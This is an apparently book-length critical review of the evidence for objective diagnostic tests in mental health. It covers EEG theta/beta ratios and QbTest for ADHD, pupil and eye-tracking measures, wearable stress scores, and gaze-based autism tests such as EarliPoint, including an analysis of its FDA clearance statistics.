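*EEG for Diagnosis of Adult ADHD* (Adamou, Fullen and Jones, 2020) includes a study of 871 people in which the theta/beta ratio was no higher in young people with ADHD than in other young people, and was lower in adults with ADHD than in other adults. In the same study, disruptive behaviour disorders and depression had opposite effects on the ratio.

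### The case for NEBA

Snyder and colleagues proposed a use for the ratio other than distinguishing children with ADHD from healthy children. They wanted to know whether, among children already referred for problems with attention or behaviour, it could identify those whose symptoms had a better explanation than ADHD. Criterion E of the American diagnostic manual requires clinicians to rule out such explanations.

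The study recruited 364 children and adolescents aged 6 to 17 at 13 American clinics and analysed the 275 with complete data. A clinician at each site carried out a full evaluation over several visits and classed the child as positive, negative or uncertain for ADHD. A separate team recorded the EEG. The researchers then combined the two by a rule they had fixed in advance:

- If the clinician said negative, the result stayed negative.
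- If the clinician said positive or uncertain and the ratio was high, the result supported ADHD.
- If the clinician said positive or uncertain and the ratio was low or moderate, the result was "less likely to meet criterion E", with a recommendation to test for other conditions.

The reference standard was the joint opinion of a psychiatrist, a psychologist and a paediatrician at one specialist clinic. They read each child's file without seeing the EEG result or the site clinician's diagnosis.

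Site clinicians diagnosed ADHD in 209 children, and the specialists confirmed it in 116. Of the other 93, 85 had a low or moderate EEG ratio. Adding EEG to the clinicians' diagnosis raised overall agreement with the specialists from 61% to 88%. Specificity rose from 36% to 94%, while sensitivity fell from 89% to 82%. The combined result matched the specialists' diagnosis in 35 of the 36 uncertain cases.

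These are impressive results, and much of the design was sound. The children were typical clinic patients, the researchers set the cut-offs using older data, independent agencies held the records, and the regulator repeated the analysis. Replication would be useful because Snyder worked for NEBA Health, the company behind the device. The company was also allowed to keep its cut-offs secret, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test on their own equipment.

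The 61% is the weaker figure, as the researchers acknowledge, because it rests on assumptions. They counted every "uncertain" as a negative. They also counted a clinician's diagnosis of ADHD as wrong whenever the specialists thought the child was less likely to meet criterion E, although such a child might still need treatment for ADHD symptoms. In 93 cases, the researchers preferred the judgement of three people reading a file to that of the clinician who had examined the child. They calculated the 88% by applying the rule afterwards, so no clinician had used a ratio to change a diagnosis.

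The ratio's *d* was much larger when the standard was the specialists' diagnoses (1.53) than when it was the site clinicians' (0.38). The table converts these and the earlier figures into two more intuitive measures, assuming two bell curves of equal width. Overlap is the share of the two curves that coincide.

| Comparison | Cohen's *d* | Overlap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early study (implied by 86% and 98%) | 3.1 | 12% | 0.99 |
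| Arns and colleagues, nine studies | 0.62 | 76% | 0.67 |
| van Dijk and colleagues, largest of ten comparisons | 0.22 | 91% | 0.56 |
| Snyder and colleagues, site clinicians' diagnoses | 0.38 | 85% | 0.61 |
| Snyder and colleagues, specialists' opinion | 1.53 | 44% | 0.86 |

Snyder and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that ordinary clinicians overdiagnose ADHD, so that the diagnoses, rather than the ratio, got worse over the years. Their evidence is a graph of six earlier studies, in which the gap between groups shrank as ADHD diagnoses became more common in the United States. But any two things that change steadily over the same years will produce such a graph. Looser diagnosis should also have lowered the average ratio of the ADHD groups, whereas Arns and colleagues found that the ratio of the control groups had risen.

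Professional bodies have mostly been unconvinced. In 2009 Kanda and colleagues reported that the American Neuropsychiatric Association favoured using quantitative EEG in ADHD, while the American Academy of Neurology and its Brazilian counterpart opposed routine use. Kanda and colleagues also warned that the ratio changes in other neurological and psychiatric conditions. In a 2016 practice advisory, written after NEBA's authorisation, the American Academy of Neurology told clinicians not to use the ratio to confirm an ADHD diagnosis outside research.

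### What else can raise the ratio?

Work published in 2026 helps to explain why the ratio is such an ambiguous measure. Every EEG recording has more power at slow frequencies than at fast ones, even when it contains no rhythm at all. This background falls off smoothly, roughly as

power = 1 ÷ *f*^*k*

where *f* is the frequency and *k* determines how steeply the power falls. Imagine a recording that consists only of background, with theta defined as 4–8 cycles a second and beta as 13–30. If *k* is 1, the theta/beta ratio is 3.5. If *k* is 1.5, it is 6.6. The ratio has nearly doubled without any theta waves.

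The alpha rhythm, which lies between theta and beta at around 10 cycles a second, causes a similar problem. It speeds up as children grow, at a rate that varies from child to child. If a child's alpha rhythm is slow, the software counts some of it as theta.

Strzelczyk and colleagues tested whether any reasonable way of calculating the ratio would separate children with ADHD from healthy children. They ran all 576 combinations of the choices earlier researchers had made, an approach called *multiverse analysis*. The choices were whether the children's eyes were open or closed, which electrodes to use, whether to use fixed frequency bands or adjust them to each child's alpha rhythm, how to handle the background, and whether to include children on medication or with other diagnoses. After exclusions, the main sample had 228 healthy young people, 465 with the inattentive type of ADHD and 429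 with the combined type (inattentive and hyperactive).

In the main comparisons, which apply to boys, the ratio was not significantly higher for the inattentive type than for healthy controls in any of the 576 analyses. For the combined type it was significantly higher in 11 (2%), fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Differences appeared in some combinations of age, sex and alpha frequency, in up to 15% of analyses, but they came mainly from the background activity and the alpha rhythm. A second sample of 381 gave similar results. Strzelczyk and colleagues published the work in *eLife*, whose editors gave its evidence their highest grade.

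The study also partly tests Snyder's explanation. If the ratio fails only because clinicians mistake other conditions for ADHD, it should do better when researchers leave out children with other diagnoses. In the half of the 576 analyses that left them out, the inattentive group still showed no difference. The test isn't decisive, because the remaining groups were smaller and the specialists in Snyder's study looked for a wider range of problems, including poor eyesight and head injuries. To settle the question, researchers would have to repeat Snyder's design with a new team of specialists and published cut-offs.

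Ramakrishnan, NavaneethaKrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Transdiagnostic EEG Signatures in ASD and ADHD*, still describe high theta and low beta as the most frequently replicated resting EEG finding in ADHD, though they limit the raised theta/beta ratio to "subsets" of patients. Their review covers 68 sources, but one person screened them and nobody formally assessed their risk of bias. Counting positive reports also gives weight to the small early studies that later work failed to confirm. They also warn that medication, sleep, age and time of day all affect the recording.

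### A difference between groups is not a diagnosis

With enough data, researchers can detect a difference between two averages that is far too small to sort individuals. A good example is a 2026 study of pupil size in ADHD, which *Scientists Find a Subtle Clue to ADHD Hidden in The Eyes* (Öz, 2026) describes for a general audience. Saumya Yadav and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 50 Chilean children aged 10 to 12, of whom 28 had combined-type ADHD. The children did a memory task 160 times while a tracker measured their pupils 1,000 times a second. The group sizes match those in *A pupil size, eye-tracking and neuropsychological dataset from ADHD children*, a public dataset of 28 children with ADHD, 17 of whom did the task both on and off medication, and 22 without.

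In unmedicated children with ADHD, the size of the pupil response varied about 23% more from trial to trial than in the other children, according to a statistical model of thousands of trials. When the researchers compared the children directly, using one value per child, the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

The overlap between the groups depends on how much children vary within each group. If the standard deviation within each group were 40% of the average, a 23% gap would give a *d* of about 0.6, and the groups would overlap by roughly 77%. Adding trials would not remove the real differences between healthy children.

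It is also unclear what the variability reflects. The children's pupils responded more strongly and more consistently when they had taken methylphenidate, a common ADHD medicine. The medicine may have caused this without steadying their attention, because it acts directly on the systems that control the pupil. The two sessions were also about six months apart on average, so the children had grown older and had practised the task. Yadav told Öz that it was too early to use pupil measurements for diagnosis.

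Other studies have found effects in other pupil measures. The 2026 review of resting pupils cites reports of larger pupils in ADHD. But in *Temporal variability in pupillary asymmetry reflects ADHD-related traits*, a study of young children without a diagnosis, average pupil size was unrelated to ratings of ADHD symptoms. Only the variation over time in the size difference between the left and right pupils was related to the ratings. If each study finds its effect in a different measure, some of those effects are probably due to chance.

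In *Eye‐Tracking Phenotypes Across the Depressive Spectrum*, Chen and Huang (2026) recorded the eye movements of 183 adults in China, of whom 61 had major depression, 61 had milder symptoms and 61 had neither. The tasks produced 539 usable measures, of which 35 differed between the groups at the usual 5% threshold. Chance alone would produce about 27. After correction for the number of tests, three differences remained. Two were in how long people took to look at a target at the side of the screen, and the third was in accuracy on the *antisaccade* task, in which people must look away from a target that suddenly appears.

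Classifiers that combined many of the measures still put about 90% of people in the right group, and another model in the same study reached 93%. Weak measures can be accurate in combination, and Chen and Huang were careful to select measures using only the training data. But each test set held only about 28 people, so one misclassified person changed the accuracy by more than three percentage points. Chen and Huang did not test the models on people from another hospital or at a later date.

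Even if the accuracy holds up, the models may be detecting something that accompanies depression rather than depression itself. Insomnia affected 42 of the 61 people with major depression and 2 of the 61 in the healthy group, and tired people react more slowly. The depressed group also had much higher anxiety scores, and the records of their medication were incomplete. The study had no comparison groups of people with insomnia or anxiety but no depression, so it can't show whether the eye movements reflect depression, insomnia or anxiety. This matters to clinicians because the treatments differ.

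The differences in pupil response between groups in the study of depressed teenagers were modest. The largest was equivalent to a *d* of about 0.5, which means that the groups' distributions overlap by 80% and the AUC is 0.64.

Combining a signal with other evidence can help, but the reported sensitivity and specificity may come from different ways of combining them. EMJ's *Ocular Biomarkers for ADHD Classification* reports on a 2026 study of an eye test used with standard rating scales, which projected 95% sensitivity for screening and 96% specificity for confirming a diagnosis. No single rule in the report achieves both figures. Counting a child as positive if either test is positive catches more cases but raises more false alarms, while requiring both to be positive does the reverse.

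### Stress scores from wearable devices

Garmin watches estimate stress from heart rate and the variation in time between heartbeats. Siepe, Fried and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data in a Large Student Sample*, compared the watches' readings with the self-reports of nearly 800 students in the Netherlands, who wore a watch for three months and answered questions on their phones several times a day. The watch's stress score had almost no association with the stress that the students reported. Agreement was better for sleep.

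Self-reports are not a perfect reference standard either, since people may not notice that they are tense. But a heart also beats faster during an exciting film, after coffee or while climbing stairs. The watch may measure bodily arousal quite well but mislabel it as stress. A psychologist who sees a high stress score could ask what the client was doing at the time.

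## How well do gaze tests identify autism?

Gaze tests for autism have stronger evidence than the theta/beta ratio or a watch's stress score, because their developers have repeatedly checked them against specialists' diagnoses. Autism affects how people communicate and relate to others, and clinicians diagnose it by observing behaviour and interviewing parents. Autistic children often look at social scenes differently from other children, so recording where a child looks may help with diagnosis.

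The best-documented gaze test is EarliPoint, from the American company EarliTec Diagnostics. Warren Jones and Ami Klin, who led the research behind it, founded the company in 2020, according to The Transmitter's *Tablet-based tool to spot autism validated in two studies* (2023). *Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review of authorised products, notes that the main trial's lead and senior authors own shares in the company and hold patents licensed to it. Nearly all of EarliPoint's accuracy figures come from its developers' own studies.

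### From videos to a score

In *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* (Jones, Klaiman and colleagues, 2023), toddlers watched 14 videos of children about their age playing and talking together. The videos lasted about 12 and a half minutes in total, and an infrared eye tracker recorded where each toddler looked. Software then checked the quality of each recording, including how accurate the calibration was and how long the child had watched, and gave no result if the quality was too low. Only 17 of 1,089 toddlers failed this check.

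To work out which looks mattered, the researchers first recorded 719 toddlers aged 16 to 30 months, 333 of whom had autism. For each moment of the videos, the software mapped where the children were looking. It found the moments when most of the children without autism looked at about the same place, more often than chance would explain. From the same recordings, it then found moments when most of the autistic children looked elsewhere, such as at a toy, a patch of strong colour or an object in the background.

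A new child's score, called the Diagnostic Index Score, depends on where the child looks at those moments. It usually lies between −30 and +30, and a low score means the child's looking resembles that of the autistic group. Nobody reviews the recording by hand, and the report takes less than half an hour.

Anyone who searches 12 minutes of video for the moments that best separate two groups will find some that do so by luck. The researchers therefore fixed the moments and the cut-off before testing them on 370 children whose data had not been used to choose them.

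The report also contains three "severity indices", for social disability, verbal ability and nonverbal ability. The researchers built them in a similar way, by finding moments when children's looking correlated with their scores on standard tests. The social index predicts the total score on the ADOS-2, a session in which an examiner plays with the child and rates the child's behavior. The other two predict scores on the Mullen scales, a test of early development.

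In the 370 new children, the correlations with the standard tests were −0.72 for social disability (a lower index means more disability), 0.59 for verbal ability and 0.53 for nonverbal ability. Jones and colleagues write that the indices explain 69%, 63% and 49% of the variation in the standard scores, after correcting for error in the standard tests. Squaring the correlations gives 52%, 35% and 28%, which is closer to how well a clinician can predict a child's actual test scores from the index.

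The social index's correlation of 0.72 with the ADOS-2 also overstates how well it measures severity. The autistic children averaged 19.4 points on the ADOS-2, and the other children who took it averaged 5.5. An index that only separated the two groups, and could not rank children within them, would still correlate with the ADOS-2 at about 0.5. The social index does better than that, so it probably carries some information about severity, but much of its correlation comes from the difference between the groups.

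### The 2023 studies

The same team published a larger test in a second paper, *Eye-Tracking-Based Measurement of Social Visual Engagement Compared With Expert Clinical Diagnosis* (2023). They enrolled 499 children at six American specialist centres and obtained usable recordings from 475. In all three studies, the specialists did not know the gaze result and the staff running the eye tracker did not know the diagnosis.

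| Study | Children with a result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 711 | 81.9% | 89.9% |
| Replication | 361 | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| Six centres, all children | 475 | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Six centres, diagnosis certain | 335 | 78.0% | 85.4% |

The test still worked on new children, a check that many gaze classifiers have never undergone. But specificity fell by almost eight points between discovery and replication, probably in part because the researchers had chosen the cut-off that worked best in the discovery group. Sensitivity was lower still at the six centres.

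Many of the children without autism in the first two studies may also have been easy to recognise. In the discovery study, those who took the Mullen scales had an average verbal age of 24 months, in a group whose average age was 22 months. The autistic children had an average verbal age of 13 months at 23 months old. In the replication study, screening sent only 69 of the 184 children without autism on to the ADOS-2. Clinics have the harder task of telling autistic children from those who talk late for other reasons, and these figures suggest that the studies included relatively few late talkers without autism.

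Lonnie Zwaigenbaum, a paediatrician at the University of Alberta who took no part in the research, told The Transmitter that established diagnostic tests for this age group do better than EarliPoint. The toddler version of the ADOS has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% to 90%. The comparison is biased towards the ADOS, because specialists usually know the ADOS result when they make the diagnosis that serves as the reference standard. Zwaigenbaum also said that EarliPoint is easier to give and needs no specialised clinical training.

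Jones and colleagues acknowledged that they still needed data on how repeatable the measurements are. Without such data, a clinician can't put a margin of error around a child's score.

### What the 2026 clearance counts

On 5 March 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared EarliPoint for children aged 16 to 95 months (just under 8 years), raising the upper limit from 30 months. The clearance letter and its summary, which Innolitics reproduces in full, define three results. A score of 0 or below is "consistent with autism", a score above 0 and up to 3 is "borderline", and a higher score is "not consistent with autism". Earlier versions had no borderline result, so a score of 2 was negative.

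The headline figures for all ages are 80.2% sensitivity and 81.3% specificity, based on 676 of the 1,064 children in the two trials. The table shows what happened to the rest.

| Outcome | Children | Share of 1,064 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert certain, clear gaze result, and the two agreed | 546 | 51% |
| Expert certain, clear gaze result, and the two disagreed | 130 | 12% |
| Expert certain, gaze result borderline | 136 | 13% |
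| Expert uncertain | 252 | 24% |

The 51% means that the headline figures describe children who were easy for both the expert and the software to classify. It isn't an accuracy figure, because the children with uncertain diagnoses had gaze results too, and some of those agreed with the expert's best guess.

The borderline result matters more for older children. Among children with certain diagnoses, 108 of the 477 older ones (23%) had a borderline score, compared with 28 of the 335 younger ones (8%). The next table gives sensitivity and specificity under three ways of counting the children with borderline scores. The last row is calculated from the published counts.

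| Borderline scores | 16–30 months | 31–95 months | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 84.8% / 84.0% | 77.1% / 78.6% | 80.2% / 81.3% |
| Counted as negative | 78.0% / 85.4% | 63.5% / 84.5% | 69.0% / 84.9% |
| Counted as positive | 86.0% / 76.8% | 81.1% / 56.7% | 83.0% / 65.6% |

Leaving out borderline scores raises EarliPoint's sensitivity without identifying any more autistic children. Among the older children, the test was positive for 155 of the 244 autistic children, but 43 of the 244 had borderline scores, so the calculation divides 155 by 201. The borderline band lies entirely on what used to be the negative side of the cut-off, so leaving it out removes missed cases from the calculation but no false positives. The younger group had 27 false positives both before and after the change.

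The treatment of borderline scores also affects whether the test appears to work as well in older children as in toddlers, which was the question before the regulator. The summary calls the new version, with 77.1% sensitivity in older children, "substantially equivalent" to the previously cleared version, with 78.0% in toddlers. But the 78.0% counts borderline scores as negative, while the 77.1% leaves them out. Counting them as negative in both groups gives 78.0% for toddlers and 63.5% for older children, with 95% confidence intervals that do not overlap (70.5–84.3% and 57.1–69.6%). Leaving them out of both gives 84.8% and 77.1%. Either way, the test identified a smaller share of the older autistic children. This may be because children who reach school age without a diagnosis tend to have subtler signs, but the published figures cannot show whether that is the cause.

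The trial of older children was registered in advance, and Syfrah (2023) reproduces the entry. The entry defines sensitivity as the share of autistic children who test positive on the device, and specificity as the share of the other children who test negative. Taken literally, these definitions give a sensitivity of 63.5% and a specificity of 56.7%, because a borderline score is neither positive nor negative.

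The entry also shows that the trial could enrol typically developing children, in whom autism should be easier to rule out than in children with delays. The clearance covers only children about whom a parent or professional has concerns, so specificity among children tested in clinics may be lower than 78.6%.

### An error in the likelihood ratios

The clearance summary also gives a likelihood ratio for each of the three results, which is the most useful form for a clinician. For the older children, only two of the three ratios agree with the published counts.

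| Older children (31–95 months) | Positive | Borderline | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 155 | 43 | 46 | 244 |
| No autism | 36 | 65 | 132 | 233 |
| Likelihood ratio from the counts | 4.11 | 0.63 | 0.33 | |
| Likelihood ratio in the summary | 4.11 | 0.63 | 0.18 | |

The negative ratio is the share of autistic children who tested negative divided by the share of other children who did: (46 ÷ 244) ÷ (132 ÷ 233) = 0.33. The summary's 0.18 is the correct figure for the younger children, with the same confidence interval, so someone probably copied it into the wrong column. The summary's figure for all ages, 0.26, also points to a mistake, because it should lie between the figures for the two age groups.

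The difference is large enough to mislead. If half of the older children at a clinic have autism, a ratio of 0.18 would mean that a child who tests negative still has a 15% chance of autism. The correct ratio makes it 25%. The summary's negative predictive value for this group, 74.2%, fits the larger figure because it implies a chance of about 26%.

With the corrected ratio, a clinician can work out what each result means for an older child at different base rates:

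| Chance of autism | Before the test: 50% | Before the test: 25% |
|---|---|---|
| After a positive result | 80% | 58% |
| After a borderline result | 39% | 17% |
| After a negative result | 25% | 10% |

The right-hand column may be more realistic for a general clinic than for a specialist centre. Until 2025 the clearance limited EarliPoint to "specialized developmental disabilities centers". The FDA (2025) accepted new wording that lets any qualified clinician use it for children with a known concern. The company submitted no new clinical data for the change, which the FDA document describes as a clarification. The two trials behind the current clearance took place at specialist centres or university and children's hospitals, and about half of the children in them whose diagnosis was certain had autism.

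### Is there a good reason for the exclusions?

The company defends its borderline category by arguing that autism has no sharp boundary and that children close to the cut-off may need a longer assessment before anyone decides. This is sensible, because a small change in a score can easily flip a label (Section 2), and reporting doubt is better than forcing an answer. The label also reflects how little a borderline result reveals, since a ratio of 0.63 hardly changes the odds.

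However, the summary also argues that borderline children are "a distinct profile" and not a blend of positives and negatives, because the confidence intervals for the three likelihood ratios do not overlap. The intervals cannot show that. If researchers divide any informative score into three bands, the middle band will have a likelihood ratio between the other two, and with enough people the intervals will not overlap. For example, adults of medium height are less likely to be men than tall adults and more likely than short ones, but that does not make them a distinct profile. The 136 borderline children in the trials look very much like a blend, since 55 had autism and 81 did not.

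The correction also weakens the statistical evidence. With the ratio of 0.33, the interval for a negative result in older children runs from about 0.25 to 0.44, and the interval for a borderline result begins at 0.45, so the two still do not overlap but are only about 0.01 apart.

The company excluded uncertain diagnoses for a different reason. When an expert is unsure, a disagreement with the software may be the expert's mistake, so an uncertain reference standard limits how accurate any test can appear. The company had also planned the exclusion, since the registration of the older-age trial already lists a "clinically certain" diagnosis as the standard. Excluding uncertain cases after seeing the results would have been much more suspicious.

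But these are the children for whom a clinician most needs help. For the younger group, the 2025 FDA document gives results for all 475 children and for the 335 with certain diagnoses, so subtraction gives the results for the 140 uncertain cases. Among these, EarliPoint agreed with the expert's best guess in 40 of the 71 children whom the expert thought autistic and in 47 of the 69 others. That is 62% agreement, compared with 82% when the expert was certain. A positive result had a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, so it would raise a 50% chance of autism to only 64%.

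The extra disagreement in uncertain cases probably arises both because the experts made some mistakes and because EarliPoint does worse with ambiguous children. If EarliPoint were just as accurate in uncertain cases as in certain ones, the experts would have to be wrong in about 31% of their uncertain diagnoses, compared with 50% if they had guessed at random. An error rate of 31% is possible, but high for specialists who had examined the child for hours. Researchers could find out by assessing the 140 children again at age 4 or 5, when the diagnosis is usually clearer, and checking whether the early gaze result or the early expert opinion better predicted the later diagnosis. The 2026 summary includes no results for the 112 older children with uncertain diagnoses.

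The company also argues that uncertain diagnoses were unusually rare in its trials, at 23.7%, compared with 40% and 29.5% in two earlier publications. But the 29.5% probably comes from one of those same trials. It exactly matches the rate in EarliPoint's trial of younger children (140 of 475), and Klaiman, the first author of the publication reporting it, was also a researcher on that trial. The overall rate is lower because only 19% of the older children had uncertain diagnoses, and their trial was open to typically developing children, whose diagnosis is seldom in doubt.

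EarliPoint's accuracy in children whose diagnoses experts were certain about is relevant if the test is useful mainly in place of a missing expert. A family doctor without specialist training, for example, may be unsure about a child whom an expert would classify easily. That accuracy is much less relevant to a specialist who has already seen the child and still can't decide.

### Evidence from ordinary use

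Trials select their children and supervise their staff, so the test also needs to be studied in clinics that have bought it. A retrospective study of five clinical sites, covering August 2023 to November 2025, has been submitted to a journal. AUCD's entry for the study, *Real-world performance of an eye-tracking-based diagnostic aid for autism spectrum disorder*, lists device success rates and expert diagnoses as the main outcomes but gives no results. When they appear, readers will need to know whether the clinicians saw the gaze result before making the diagnosis. If they did, some of the agreement will come from clinicians following the software.

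The same problem affects a report from Nicklaus Children's Health System in Florida, which uses eye tracking at four outpatient centres. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Bringing autism diagnosis closer to home* (2026) states that the health system has identified no false positives, and that a small number of children with negative results later received a diagnosis of mild to moderate autism, but it gives no counts. In the trials, about 19% of positive results were false. At that rate, there would be less than a 2% chance of finding no false positives among 20 positive results.

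This could have happened innocently if the centres had few positive results or tested mostly children with obvious signs. If three-quarters of the children had autism, about 7% of positive results would be wrong, and a set of 20 positive results would contain no errors about a quarter of the time.

A third explanation is that nobody was looking for false positives. When a child wrongly tests negative, the difficulties continue, so the parents come back and a clinician discovers the mistake. A child who wrongly tests positive receives a diagnosis that agrees with the test and starts therapy, which may be credited for any improvement. To confirm the claim, the centres would need to publish the number of positive results and have specialists who haven't seen the gaze report reassess a random sample of those children. Finding no errors among 20 children would still be compatible with a true error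 rate of 14%, while finding none among 100 would lower the upper limit to 3%.

The article also quotes 78% sensitivity and 85% specificity for EarliPoint without mentioning that these figures apply only to children whose diagnosis clinicians were certain about, and it credits them to the wrong one of the two 2023 papers. It does not give the sensitivity for all children, which was 71%.

The University of Nebraska Medical Center uses the test to shorten evaluations from the usual four hours to two when the clinician and the parents are both confident that a child has autism. If such children have a 90% chance of autism, a positive result raises this to about 98% and a negative result lowers it to about 70%, using the all-ages ratios. Neither result would overturn the diagnosis, so the shorter evaluation depends mostly on the clinician's judgement in choosing the children. Parents and staff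 say they are satisfied with it.

A different gaze test has much higher reported accuracy. In *Real-world application of an eye-tracking device for autism screening and diagnosis*, Al Shaban, Frazier and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 536 adults who tried the device at conference booths in Dubai, Qatar and the United States. The device scored how much each person looked at social and nonsocial images. The researchers report an AUC of 0.997, with 100% sensitivity and 99.4% specificity.

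These figures, including the perfect sensitivity, are a weak guide to how the test would perform in a clinic on a two-year-old whose parents are worried. The participants were adults who already knew their diagnosis and chose to stop at the booth, and some attended a conference on autism research. The test was checked only against their own statements about whether they had a diagnosis. The researchers did not record age, education or IQ, which can all affect gaze, and they decided to analyse the data only after collecting it for a demonstration. They report five false positives, which would give a specificity of about 98.9% among roughly 470 people without a diagnosis. The best cut-off in the data (0.555) was almost the same as the one from their earlier clinical study (0.56), which counts in the test's favour.

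The GeoPref test measures whether a toddler prefers moving geometric shapes to moving people. According to the 2026 systematic review *The Diagnostic Potential of Eye Tracking to Detect Autism Spectrum Disorder*, it has 98% specificity but only 17–33% sensitivity. A positive result is 8 to 16 times as common in autistic children as in others, which makes it stronger evidence of autism than a positive EarliPoint result. A negative result does almost nothing to rule out autism, because most autistic toddlers also test negative.

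### Tablets and phones

EarliPoint needs its own eye tracker. Several groups are trying to get similar information from an ordinary phone or tablet camera, which would let parents test a child at home. Webcam estimates of gaze can be off by several centimetres (section 2), so these tools usually combine gaze with other behaviour.

The best-studied app is SenseToKnow, which a team at Duke University is developing for tablets. The child watches short videos and plays a bubble-popping game while the camera records, and software analyses the child's social and attentional responses. Duke Engineering's *Tablet-based AI App Measures Multiple Behavioral Indicators to Screen for Autism* describes a study of 475 children at routine check-ups. Of these, 49 were later diagnosed with autism and 98 with developmental delay without autism. The app's sensitivity for autism was 87.8% and its specificity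 was 80.8%. It also scores the quality of each recording and its confidence in the result, so a clinician can tell a poor recording from a clear negative.

These children came for ordinary check-ups, so the study is closer to real screening than the EarliPoint trials. If the specificity held for all 426 children without autism, including those with delays, about 82 of them would test positive, along with 43 of the 49 autistic children. Only about a third of the positive results would be correct.

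In a 2025 study, parents of 620 toddlers aged 16 to 40 months used the SenseToKnow app at home. Musich, in *Validation of a Mobile App for Remote Autism Screening in Toddlers*, describes its accuracy as comparable to that of established screening tools. That is reasonable for a first screen, but not for a diagnosis.

*Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children*, published in August 2026 by the Duke team and Guillermo Sapiro of Princeton University, deals with children who have both autism and ADHD. About 40–60% of autistic people also have an ADHD diagnosis. ADHD can hide autism, and about a fifth of children with both are diagnosed with autism 12 to 20 months later than autistic children without ADHD. The researchers wanted to know whether the app, in children aged 3 to 8, measures autism specifically or developmental differences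 in general, according to Duke Center for Autism's *Screening App Identifies Autism-Associated Behaviors in Children With and Without Co-Occurring ADHD*.

The app picked up autism-related behaviour in autistic children with and without ADHD, which suggests that restlessness does not hide the signs of autism. Clinicians also need to know whether a child who has ADHD but not autism would test positive, which requires a comparison group of such children. Telling the two conditions apart may well be difficult. The paper cites a study by Jaiswal and colleagues in which models trained on parents' reports separated children with either condition from other children well, but did relatively poorly at distinguishing between autism, ADHD and the combination.

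Sapiro told Princeton Engineering that the team wants to give the app to clinicians first, and compared it to a blood test whose result a doctor explains to the patient. Other developers are aiming at parents. Yesil Science's *Smartphones screen children for autism using eye tracking* (2026) describes a smartphone tool that could let families screen a child at home and avoid long waiting lists. About 1 in 36 American children has autism. If every family used a home test with the likelihood ratio of a positive EarliPoint result (4.6), only about 12% of the positive results would be right, and worried families with the other 88% would join the waiting lists.

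Phone tests also lose more recordings. *Neurobehavioral Assessment of Sensorimotor Function in Autism Using Smartphone Technology* tested BlinkLab, which measures reflexes and other responses rather than gaze alone, in 536 children aged 3 to 12. Only 431 (80%) completed it successfully, compared with 95% in EarliPoint's six-centre study. The success rate differed between autistic and other children, so the test's accuracy among those who finish can be quite different from its accuracy among all who start.

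## Do reaction-time tests help to diagnose ADHD?

Psychologists have used continuous performance tests since 1956, so there is far more evidence about them than about gaze tests for autism. In a randomised trial of one of them, QbTest, clinicians saw the results for some children but not for others. Researchers can therefore check both how well the results identify ADHD on their own and what changes when clinicians see them.

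### What happens during a QbTest

The Swedish company Qbtech sells QbTest for people aged 6 to 60. The person sits at a computer in a quiet room, wears a headband with a small reflector, and presses a button when certain shapes appear. Each test costs £31.20 before tax, according to *Digital technologies for assessing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)* (2024), guidance from NICE, which assesses health technologies for England.

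*Clinical and cost-effectiveness of technologies for the assessment of attention deficit hyperactivity* (Tomlinson, Ward and colleagues, 2025), the review behind the guidance, describes two versions of the test for different ages. Children aged 6 to 12 see a grey circle, with or without a cross, for a tenth of a second, and press only when there is no cross. A new shape appears every two seconds, for a total of 450 in 15 minutes. Older children and adults see 600 red or blue circles and squares over 20 minutes, and press only when a shape matches the one before it in both form and colour. Their version therefore also tests short-term memory.

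During the task, an infrared camera follows the reflector and records how much the head moves. Most continuous performance tests measure only attention and impulsivity, and Qbtech added the camera because hyperactivity is the third core symptom of ADHD.

The software reduces the session to three scores. The activity score comes from head movement, the inattention score mainly from missed targets and slow or erratic responses, and the impulsivity score mainly from presses on the wrong shapes. Each is a *Q-score*, the number of standard deviations between the person's result and the average for people of the same sex and age without ADHD. A Q-score of 1.5, equivalent to a T-score of 65, means that the performance was unusual but does not identify the cause.

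Tomlinson and colleagues found no standard threshold for a positive result, because the scores are meant to inform a clinician's judgement. But calculating sensitivity requires a threshold, and the developers have recommended 1.5. If the three scores were independent, 19% of ordinary people would score above 1.5 on at least one.

### How accurate is the test alone?

*Protocol investigating the clinical utility of an objective measure of activity* (Hall, Walker and colleagues, 2014) cites unpublished data from Qbtech, the developer of QbTest, that gave a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 92%. Later figures are lower. *Digital Mental Health* cites a meta-analysis of 15 QbTest studies that found a sensitivity of 78%, a specificity of 70% and an AUC of 0.72, although some of the meta-analysis's authors had ties to Qbtech. Tomlinson and colleagues, who are independent of the company, pooled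 the studies again and found a similar sensitivity (79%) but a specificity of only 59%. Results varied so much between studies that the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 42% to 74%.

Other continuous performance tests do no better. *Clinical Utility of Continuous Performance Tests for Identification of ADHD* (Arrondo, Mulraney and colleagues, 2024) combined 19 studies of commercial tests in children and adolescents. Overall scores had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 71%. Missed targets alone did worse (63% and 74%), and presses on the wrong stimulus did worst (59% and 66%), even though psychologists usually treat such presses as the sign of impulsivity.

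Results from ordinary practice with adults are even weaker. *The Quantified Behavioral Test* (2020) compares QbTest scores with clinicians' diagnoses of adult patients. With the recommended cut-off of 1.5, the activity score had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 48%. The AUC was 0.65 for activity, 0.56 for inattention and 0.54 for impulsivity, so the last two scores were barely better than guessing.

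The table shows what each pair of figures would mean for a clinician if half of the people tested had ADHD.

| Source of the figures | Sensitivity / specificity | Chance of ADHD after a positive result | Chance of ADHD after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qbtech's unpublished data | 85% / 92% | 91% | 14% |
| Meta-analysis of 15 QbTest studies | 78% / 70% | 72% | 24% |
| Tomlinson and colleagues, QbTest | 79% / 59% | 66% | 26% |
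| Arrondo and colleagues, various tests | 75% / 71% | 72% | 26% |
| Adult patients, QbTest activity score | 68% / 48% | 57% | 40% |

A result that raises the chance of ADHD from 50% to 66% or 72% is useful, but the diagnosis remains uncertain. In the adult clinic, the activity score changed the odds very little in either direction.

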